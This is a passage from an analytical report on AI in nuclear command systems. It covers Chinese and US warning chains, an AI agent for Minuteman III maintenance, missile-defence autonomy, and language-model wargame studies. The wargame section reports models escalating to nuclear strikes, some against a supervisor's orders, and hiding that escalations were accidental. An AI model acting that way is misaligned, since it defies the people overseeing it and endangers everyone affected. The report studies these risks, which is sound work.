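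The leadership therefore seems likely to keep the launch order in human hands, because it wants central control, but to automate nearly everything that comes before it, from checking the missiles to combining warning data, because it mistrusts its officers. This could still be dangerous. A duty officer who has seen colleagues disappear in a purge may think it safer to pass on a computer's alarm than to overrule it, particularly if the leadership bought the computer because it did not trust officers. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him after the false alarm of 1983, officially for failing to keep up his log, and a Chinese officer might reasonably expect a harsher punishment.

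### Two kinds of missile on one network

A war over Taiwan could make entanglement an immediate danger. American commanders would want to stop China's conventional missiles from hitting their ships and air bases. They could attack the launchers, but the command posts and communications that direct the launchers might be easier targets, and some of these may also carry nuclear orders.

Suppose the Rocket Force has ten command sites in a region and three of them also serve nuclear units. If American forces destroy five sites without knowing which are which, they have an 11 in 12 chance of hitting at least one of the three. Chinese leaders would then have to judge whether a disarming strike had begun. Caitlin Talmadge warned in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that they might conclude it had, and consider using nuclear weapons while they still could.

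AI could make this worse on both sides. An American program that finds mobile launchers may correctly recognise a DF-26 truck and still be unable to determine which warhead it carries. A Chinese program that looks for signs of a nuclear attack might treat communications failures as one of them. A conventional campaign would cause many such failures at once, and they would appear to be independent evidence even if a single strike on a shared cable had caused them all.

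Pang Hongliang, of China's National Defence University, is more optimistic about automated war in general. Pang thinks robots could fight limited wars between great powers at sea or in deserts, where few people would die and governments could manage escalation more easily. That may be true of drones sinking other drones, but it is less convincing when the targets include the networks that direct the missiles, because losing them could threaten a government's nuclear forces even if nobody died.

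A missile launch meant as a signal could also be mistaken for an attack. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an unarmed ICBM about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test since 1980, after notifying the United States. According to the Department of War, Chinese planners also see such launches as a way to show resolve during a crisis or war. American satellites would then detect an ICBM rising from China when tensions were already high, and the United States might receive advance notice late or not believe it.

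Outsiders do not know how much of the network the two kinds of missile share. China may have secret, separate channels for nuclear orders. Separation would reduce the danger most if American planners knew which command posts to avoid, but a Chinese government that feared a disarming strike would be very reluctant to tell them.

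## The United States: nuclear command, missile upkeep and missile defence

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command system than China or Russia does, which makes it easier to tell where AI is in use, where officials want it and where they have ruled it out. In late 2026 the clearest examples are defending networks against hackers and a plan to search the maintenance records of old missiles, neither of which involves the decision to launch. The pressure to act without human involvement is greatest in missile defence, because there may be only seconds to fire an interceptor.

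### New equipment for nuclear command

Much of the equipment in American NC3 dates from the Cold War and uses analogue electronics. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how this equipment is being replaced. (Peter Hays is a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, not the Hayes who analysed the missile-warning procedure.) The Space Force is preparing new infrared satellites to detect launches, and its FORGE programme is rebuilding the ground systems that receive and combine their data. The military is also upgrading the secure telephone network that links senior leaders and modernising the ground terminals for its next protected communications satellites.

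Digital equipment carries more data and is easier to connect, but it is also easier to attack. An old analogue link has little software for an intruder to corrupt. Hays sees a growing danger where old and new systems meet.

No single organisation runs the US missile warning system. Strategic Command is responsible for its integrity, while Space Command has the sensors, the warning centre and the system that fuses the data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. In his answers, given in autumn 2025 before he took over Strategic Command, Correll promised rigorous oversight, including end-to-end testing. The split in responsibility matters for AI because Space Command could install better fusion software that also made the satellite and radar reports less independent of each other, which would weaken the evidence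 Strategic Command has to vouch for.

Correll also wants to add data from "non-traditional" sensors, presumably ones not built for missile warning. They would provide more views of the same object, and more data than people could examine unaided.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, but he also stressed the need for a human decision (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, 2025). In March 2025 he told the Senate that there were opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). He promised that AI would stay subordinate to people.

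Correll has kept to this position. In a 2026 speech to an intelligence conference, he said AI could flag signs of change long before an analyst noticed them and could quickly model missions in wargames, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He ruled out replacing people in key decisions and admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology. At his command's annual symposium, he listed AI among several modernisation jobs under way, alongside new missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*.

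Commanders' speeches are better evidence of ambition than of progress. Hays found no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only continuing nuclear work they cite is on NC3 cybersecurity. Saltini and colleagues had earlier inferred that AI was very probably already entering the command system. On this evidence, they look right about the direction but perhaps too confident about the pace.

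The table sets this public evidence beside the risk levels that Hays assigns to different uses.

| Task | Public evidence by late 2026 | Risk, according to Hays |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting command networks | Scharre and Depp report continuing work | Medium if software reroutes messages past a decision-maker |
| Maintaining equipment | The Air Force has asked companies what they could offer | Low |
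| Combining warning data | The military is exploring it | High if opaque software drives a decision to launch on warning |
| Modelling options in a crisis | Correll wants decision-support and wargaming tools | High if leaders treat the advice as authoritative |
| Ordering or carrying out a launch | Officials have ruled it out | High |

Cotton also hoped AI would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Correll goes further in his written answers. He wants conventional hypersonic missiles for distant, well-defended targets, and a force with some "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities". Sterlin and his co-authors made much the same case for Russia's common pool of weapons. The drawback in both cases is that an opponent who cannot tell which kind of missile is coming may assume it is nuclear.

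### Sixty record systems and 400 missiles

The clearest American request for AI in the missile force concerns upkeep of the Minuteman III. The Air Force made it in a notice published on 24 July 2026, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) describes. The programme keeps its data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives. Staff spend many hours compiling information by hand to answer questions such as when a part may need replacing.

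The Air Force has to keep 400 Minuteman III missiles ready for longer than it planned because their replacement, the Sentinel, is years late. The first Minuteman III entered service in 1970. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Air Force could operate the missile until 2050 but would run significant maintenance risks, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026) reports that in May the service asked industry how to keep the guidance system working until then.

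The proposed tool is an AI agent, a program that completes multi-step tasks on its own. It would draw on design drawings, maintenance data and other records, and show the results in a single interface in near-real time. An engineer might ask which missiles contain valves from a suspect batch. The agent would find the part number in a drawing, look up the serial numbers in the supply records, match them to missiles through the maintenance logs and display a list.

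The notice gives AI no role in launching or operating the missiles. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified data, and a later one might include information classified as secret. The project is at a very early stage, and the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is market research that commits no money. Breaking Defense gave a deadline in August and the centre's notice gives 8 October, so the Air Force probably extended it. Earlier attempts to build a central digital system for the missile failed "due to a range of challenges", which is a reason to doubt that the data are ready for any software to use.

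### How a wrong record reaches a missile

Hays is right to rank maintenance among the low risks, since a mistake in a parts list cannot start a war. Such a mistake can still take missiles out of service or leave broken ones on alert.

Most mistakes would affect one missile, and losing one in 400 would hardly weaken the force. Some could affect two. For example, technicians might move a gyroscope from one missile to another and update only one of the two systems that record it. If the agent relied on the older entry, engineers would misjudge the age of the gyroscope in both missiles.

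A wrong rule is more serious because the agent would apply it to every missile. Suppose a valve lasts 12 years, and technicians replaced it on every missile in 2018 and inspected it in 2026. The next replacement is due in 2030, but if the agent mistook the inspection date for the replacement date, it would give 2038. If new valves take three years to make, the Air Force should order them by 2027, but it would wait until 2035 if it relied on the agent's date. If it discovered the mistake in 2030, it would have 400 missiles with expired valves and a three-year wait for new ones.

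If the agent made the opposite mistake and wrongly linked a faulty batch to 50 missiles, maintenance crews might have to open them all, and some would be off alert during the search. With either mistake, Strategic Command would give the president options based on a wrong count of usable missiles.

Engineers could check the agent's list by opening 20 missiles and comparing the valves with it. They would find a fleetwide mistake, the worst kind, at the first missile, but would probably miss scattered ones. If one missile in every 100 had a wrong record, a sample of 20 would contain no mistake 82 per cent of the time. The agent should therefore show the original record behind each answer and point out where two records conflict. Giving it read-only access would keep its mistakes out of the archive.

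The Air Force wants the tool to cut manual compilation by a "measurable amount" that it will negotiate with the contractor, but checking the tool's answers also takes time. An answer that once took ten hours to compile might now need two hours of spot checks. For a part that could stop a launch, an engineer might reasonably insist on reading every original record, which could take nine hours. The tool would then save little time on the questions where mistakes matter most, and a contract that counted only the hours of compiling would not show this.

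Combining records also makes them more attractive to spies. An intruder might need only one password to learn which missiles had which faults, rather than having to break into dozens of systems as they would today.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The American missile-defence programme, Golden Dome, is much larger and much closer to the warning chain. President Trump's executive order called for a shield that would defend the country against "any foreign aerial attack" and guarantee its ability to retaliate. Plans include interceptors in orbit and on the ground. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) suggests that the stated aim had narrowed by October 2026.

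In August the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said that contracts and other commitments had taken up 90 per cent of its funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). The programme's first large-scale tests checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). SpaceX and Northrop Grumman finished ground tests in August (Mullick, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's new ground-based interceptor passed two tests after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026).

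Golden Dome's future is less certain. *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that in November Congress was funding the government through a temporary budget and the programme was running on money already committed. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) cites an expected cost of $1 trillion, partisan disputes and the programme's close association with Trump.

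### Choosing what to shoot

The most natural use of AI in such a system is discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys and debris. A missile can release all three, and in space a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A program could learn small differences in how the objects spin, cool or reflect radar. Hays notes that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with such algorithms.

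The next job is to assign interceptors. If object *i* has a probability *q* of being a warhead, each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying it, and commanders send *n* interceptors at it, then

expected warheads getting through = sum over all objects of *q* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a defence has three interceptors, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, and faces two objects. The first object has a 90 per cent chance of being a warhead and the second a 30 per cent chance. Firing all three interceptors at the first object lets through 0.36 warheads on average. Firing two at the first and one at the second lets through 0.26, the lowest average of any allocation. Ordinary optimisation software can solve this problem for hundreds of objects, so assigning interceptors may not require machine learning.

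But the assignment depends on the earlier classification. If the discrimination program gave the second object a 5 per cent chance of being a warhead, the same software would correctly send all three interceptors at the first. If the second object was actually a warhead, no interceptor would be aimed at it, and the assignment would still look sensible to an officer.

### Seconds to approve an interceptor

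A president who doubts a warning can wait, because submarines could still retaliate hours later even if waiting meant that the United States lost its silo-based missiles. But an interceptor crew that waits too long can no longer fire.

The limit is tightest for interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile while its engines are still burning, when it is hot, easy to see and has not yet released any decoys. An approximate formula for how far away such an interceptor can be is

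reach = speed × (burn time − detection time − approval time).

The table's numbers are invented but plausible. The interceptor travels at five kilometres a second, and detecting and tracking the missile takes 60 seconds. The time an interceptor needs to accelerate is ignored. Each interceptor covers a circle, so the number needed in orbit varies roughly with the inverse square of its reach.

| Missile's burn time | Time for human approval | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with the first row |
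|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | None | 600 km | 1 |
| 180 seconds | 30 seconds | 450 km | 1.8 times |
| 140 seconds | None | 400 km | 2.3 times |
| 140 seconds | 30 seconds | 250 km | 5.8 times |

Allowing half a minute for human judgment would nearly double the number of interceptors needed in orbit. For a programme that may already cost $1 trillion, that is a strong reason to leave human judgment out. Ground-based interceptors meet warheads in the middle of their flight, which gives people minutes instead of seconds to decide.

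A likely compromise is for a commander to arm the system in advance and let software choose each shot, much as the Patriot crews did in Iraq. The software could then mistake a space launch for an attack. If it tracked 100 foreign space launches a year and misidentified one in 1,000, the system would fire at a peaceful rocket about once a decade, possibly one with astronauts aboard. Commanders could avoid most of these errors by keeping the system disarmed in peacetime. But they would arm it in a crisis, when destroying a Russian rocket over Russia could look like the start of a war.

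This is still a far smaller mistake than launching a nuclear missile, so it makes sense to let an interceptor respond to weaker evidence. A program that counts every doubtful object as a warhead, because missing one would be worse, suits an interceptor but would exaggerate the attack to a president deciding whether to retaliate. To avoid this, the warning centre needs the original tracks rather than the interceptor program's conclusions. Correll's answers show that his command is already working with Golden Dome's planners on attack warning.

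### Russia's countermeasures

Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, says they can already defeat American defences. In an interview with Krasnaya Zvezda, he described the effect of the American sites in Romania and Poland as "almost zero", according to Interfax's *Russia upgrades its strategic systems*. He said the interceptors there lack the energy to reach Russian ICBMs on northern routes. He also said that the ICBMs carry equipment to counter missile defences and have a short powered phase, which makes them almost impossible to detect, track and intercept. He named the Avangard glider and the Oreshnik missile as weapons with new types of warhead, and said that others were nearly finished.

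Karakaev has an incentive to sound confident, and "impossible to detect" is an exaggeration, since even a short burn produces a very bright plume. But a short burn would help against interceptors in orbit. In the table, cutting the burn by 40 seconds more than doubles the number of interceptors needed without human approval, and more than triples it with approval. Each reduction in the burn time of Russian missiles therefore strengthens the American case for launching interceptors without human approval.

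Karakaev described a general policy of predicting what defences the United States will build and designing missiles in advance to beat them. He did not mention Golden Dome. Under such a policy, a planned shield can provoke new weapons even if it never works, and those weapons will remain if a later president cancels the shield.

American officials also present their programme as a response to rival weapons, and each government can honestly do so. In written answers, Correll describes new Russian and Chinese weapons as attempts to defeat American missile defences, and treats them as a reason to modernise American forces.

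A missile shield that only had to protect the president from a sudden strike would be easier to justify. It would reduce the pressure to fire early, as Perimeter does, in this case because the leadership would expect to survive. But Russian planners could not be sure it would stay that small. Sensors and software built to stop a few missiles would also help to stop the few Russian missiles that survived an American first strike, the scenario Fazletdinov and Lumpov fear.

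### More time for leaders, or false confidence

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue first that there is more data than people can read, so some will go unread unless software sorts it. The Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and new satellites will add to the data they carry.

Cyber defence is a stronger argument for using AI, because attacks on a network can move faster than its operators. Hays thinks AI could detect jamming or an intrusion, send messages by another route and restore the damaged link. Correll's predecessor and Congress had already made this a priority, and Correll credits two years of dedicated funding with "tremendous strides". Scharre and Depp report that work is continuing, which suggests that the Pentagon is also persuaded. A mistake by the software might cut off a command post, as it might in Russia, but engineers can test it against real attacks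 on ordinary networks.

Hays also argues that clearer warning data could leave time for longer discussions among more decision-makers. But Correll warned in his 2026 speech that an adversary's AI could "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published by Arms Control Today, thinks this debate focuses on the wrong danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI. In his view, everyone understands the danger of automated launch, and governments can forbid the practice fairly easily. He worries more that software outside the nuclear system, in intelligence, conventional weapons and ordinary office networks,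 may give leaders false confidence in what they know.

For example, a program examining satellite pictures might label some covered lorries as missile launchers. A language model summarising the day's intelligence might then write that launchers are leaving their base, and a forecasting program that uses that summary might raise its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. The president would then hear three reports that agree, all based on one doubtful picture. A ban on AI in NC3 would not cover these programs, because none of them is part of NC3.

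Small errors also add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent steps, each right 98 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right only 67 per cent of the time. A briefing that mentions only the final step will make the conclusion seem far more certain than that.

Intelligence officers made this sort of mistake long before they had computers, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may be no different from before. He cites no nuclear crisis in which AI misled a leader. The mechanism he describes is plausible, though, and it is a concern because it would be hard to notice. Officials may not know that AI shaped a report, and automation bias would make them less likely to ask.

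Shanahan is less convincing when he says there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Six months earlier, Cotton had told the Senate that there were opportunities to adopt AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Shanahan quotes the same statement but omits that sentence. Cotton may have meant only engineering and maintenance, but the sentence is at least a sign of interest.

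As a remedy, Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. That was reasonable when agencies were running pilot projects, but GovCIO Media now puts the number of people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, at nearly 2 million. If almost every document carried the disclosure, a president would learn very little from it. It would be more useful to list the original reports behind each important conclusion and say which of them a person had read.

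He also warns about AI agents, because people find it harder to specify everything an agent must not do than to give it a task. The Minuteman tool would be an agent, though a fairly harmless one if it had read-only access.

### The cost of assurance

In a 2025 essay, Andrew Fishberg asked whether the gains from AI justify the cost of assurance, which means gathering enough evidence to trust it. For nuclear systems, Hays wants adversarial testing, independent audits, explanations that commanders can follow and continuous monitoring. These measures require money and skilled people, and whether they are worthwhile depends heavily on whether engineers can tell when the program is wrong.

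Opening a missile shows whether a maintenance tool was right about its condition, and network defenders can test their tools by attacking their own systems. But nobody can check a warning program against a real nuclear attack, so even a very expensive series of tests would measure only how well it handles simulated attacks.

Strategic Command would have to repeat much of the testing after each software update, because the update might introduce new errors. Karakaev's new missiles would require more testing even if nobody had changed the code, because a program trained on the plumes of older rockets might not recognise a missile with a shorter burn.

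## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Since 2024, language models have played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They often escalate, and in the best-known experiment almost every game passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. But the same model chose nuclear weapons in nearly every run of one experiment and almost never in another, so these results are a poor guide to what it would advise in a command post.

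### What planners want from them

A language model can summarize intelligence reports and suggest responses to a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe, who could provide a model with data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack.

Planners are also interested in wargames, in which people play the leaders of opposing sides to explore how a conflict might develop. Experts have little time to play, whereas models can play thousands of games. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists four jobs for models: playing the actors, generating possible turns of events, judging the outcome of ambiguous actions and summarising the lessons. Matlin thinks combining these jobs is dangerous. If a model plays the admiral who orders a blockade and also judges whether the blockade works, its text determines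 both what the admiral attempts and what happens.

### How text becomes a move

To measure escalation, researchers describe a crisis in a prompt, assign a language model a role and list the permitted actions. The model replies with some reasoning and a choice. Software then converts the choice to a number, using a scale that the researchers wrote beforehand. In longer games, the next prompt describes the consequences and the model chooses again.

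Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each nation chose from 27 actions, and a separate model described the results. More severe actions scored higher, from 4 points for posturing to 60 for a nuclear strike.

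All five models escalated at first, in patterns that Rivera and colleagues could not predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base, the only model whose developer had not trained it further on human ratings of its answers, behaved most severely. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 experiment with 12 later models had similar results. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

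### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had a larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

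On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a value: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw the descriptions of the actions but not these values.

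The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. An action in the nuclear part of the scale had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

At least one side reached 450 or more in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was a 40-turn game between GPT-5.2 and itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lower choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Accidents happened in 18 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

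Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these wins, a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat" and chose a limited strike. Claude's average level of escalation was nearly the same with and without a deadline.

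This result is worrying for nuclear command, where a president may have ten minutes to decide. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes and, in some cases, more aggressive wording. One told the players that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. Payne acknowledges that these differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of time completely. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

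### What the games reward

A game could count towards the well-known figure of 95 per cent without a nuclear strike, because two of the actions above 450 are threats. It is therefore slightly too strong to describe the figure, as is often done, as the share of simulated conflicts in which AI used nuclear weapons. The figure also counts games rather than decisions. If two players each had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn, at least one would do so in 48 per cent of 16-turn games.

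Payne's scoring also favoured escalation. It counted territory and military forces but not civilian deaths. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained territory automatically, whereas a real opponent could ignore it. When Claude played itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on the fifth turn. Two turns later that side threatened to destroy cities, its opponent made a weaker threat, and the side that had been behind won outright.

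*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models an even stronger incentive to launch. Nine models advised a country on the last move of what the prompt presented as a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language.

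Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more sensitive to the prompt. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the launch rate to 93 per cent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. A staff officer could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect the model's advice.

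*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a contest. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

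GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Decision | What the rules reward | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer | Nothing | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | One action on each turn of a long game | Gaining territory | Level 450 or above in 64% of games |
| Touchent | The last move of a board game | Winning | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

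The rows are not strictly comparable, since one counts games and the others count single answers, but the figures differ too much to treat any of them as the model's natural rate of nuclear use. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows how much of the escalation comes from the model and how much from the game.

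### Experts as players

Even a reliable escalation rate would mean little without data on how people play the same game. Human leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but they have faced few crises as desperate as Payne's scenarios. Payne points out that the record may make restraint look stronger than it is, because every great-power crisis happened to end without nuclear use.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison between human and language-model decisions. National-security experts and language models played the same two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. They agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that also depended on the model. How aggressive the simulated players were changed with whether the researchers had the model write out a discussion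 among the players or simply state what the team would do.

Payne cites this experiment as evidence that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The results are more mixed, and the game had no nuclear options, so it cannot provide a human baseline for the 95 per cent. Jensen and colleagues also lack human answers for comparison. Giving their scenarios to officers and diplomats, several times each, would show whether a rate of 8 to 22 per cent for nuclear threats is unusually high. Because people also change their minds, the repeated answers would provide a fair standard for judging the models' consistency.

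### From the game to the command post

No government has said that it lets a language model order a launch, and there is no public evidence that any does. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, or blindly follow a machine's advice on it. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (A secret project would presumably not have appeared among them.)

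This is a good answer to anyone who takes the 95 per cent as a forecast. But a model can influence a leader without being obeyed, because staff may use it to decide which options to present. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If three offices each ask it once, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one receives that recommendation. The leader may then hear it as that office's view rather than as one of several answers the model could have given.

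Models often answer the same prompt differently when it is repeated. In the crisis scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Repeating the question would expose this inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

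Slovic and Lin worry in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI advice could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. Automation bias would make bad advice harder to reject. Specialists at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also thought that decision support could present extreme risks. One panellist argued that slow human diplomacy can help calm a crisis, a benefit that leaders could lose by relying on faster advice.

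### Peters's case for using them

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, agrees that people must make the decision. But Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how an opponent might react. In a war with China, American planners would need to know how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response. A model could combine profiles of Chinese leaders with information about their forces, their aims and how much they had at stake.

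Peters imagines asking a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The output might be a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as a "single input" among others. Peters argues that if models can predict reactions better than people, not using them would be irresponsible.

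The argument is sound if the condition holds, but Peters offers no evidence that it does, and checking it would be hard. The invented percentages add up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. Ruling out a risk that high with 95 per cent confidence would take 24 comparable attacks, none of them met with nuclear retaliation by China. Human planners have no such record to learn from either, so the model should be judged against them.

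Payne's tournament gives some idea of how well language models predict each other's moves, though it did not test their predictions about people. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time. But all three models underestimated the opponent by 200 points or more in 6 to 11 per cent of forecasts, and some of these errors came at critical points. Just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th turn of one game, Gemini predicted that it would stay with conventional forces.

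Two studies also give reason to doubt that a model can play a particular leader. Lamparth and colleagues found that their simulations could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The experiment cannot show whether this gap reflects real differences in strategy or only the models' stereotypes.

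Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never attacked the United States when playing China in the same scenario. The test was small and informal, and Fitoussi did not find the same sensitivity to nationality in Opus 5.5. But a planner who used a model with this bias to play China would get a forecast that dangerously understated the risk of a Chinese attack.

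Better evidence would come from predicting events that happen often, such as whether a government will send ships to a disputed area or test a missile after a rival's exercise. The model and a group of analysts would record their probabilities beforehand, and researchers would compare their average errors using

error = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a ship sails after the model gave it a 70 per cent chance and the analysts 50 per cent, the model's error is 0.09 and theirs is 0.25. If the model did better over several hundred forecasts, including cases in which a government suddenly changed its behaviour, that would support Peters. Applying the result to nuclear war would still be a guess, though a better-informed one.

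Researchers should also check whether the forecasts help. They could randomly assign officers to teams with and without the tool, give some teams deliberately wrong forecasts, and see whether those teams noticed. Matlin would go further and not allow wargames that use language models to inform planning or crisis response unless their users can present a safety case that others can audit. For now, Matlin would use them only to find faults in the models.

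A more modest use of the models is to list possible reactions, without relying on them to estimate how likely each one is. Planners can judge each suggestion on its merits, but they would need to check what the list leaves out. No model in Payne's tournament ever chose the kind of concession that President Kennedy made in 1962, when he helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

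## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised or endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. The pledges rule out letting a machine start a nuclear war on its own, which few leaders seem to want. Most of the pledges still allow software to prepare nearly everything a leader sees before deciding. No government has a reliable way to check that another is keeping its pledge.

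### Who promised what

The United States is a party to all three of the best-known commitments. The earliest is a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | Wording | Form | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper, not legally binding | France cited it and the United States repeated its main terms in 2026 |
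| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a meeting, not legally binding | No known withdrawal; Trump and Xi have a broader but vaguer understanding |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act, section 1638 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in an enacted law | Reaffirmed in substance by the Trump administration in May 2026 |

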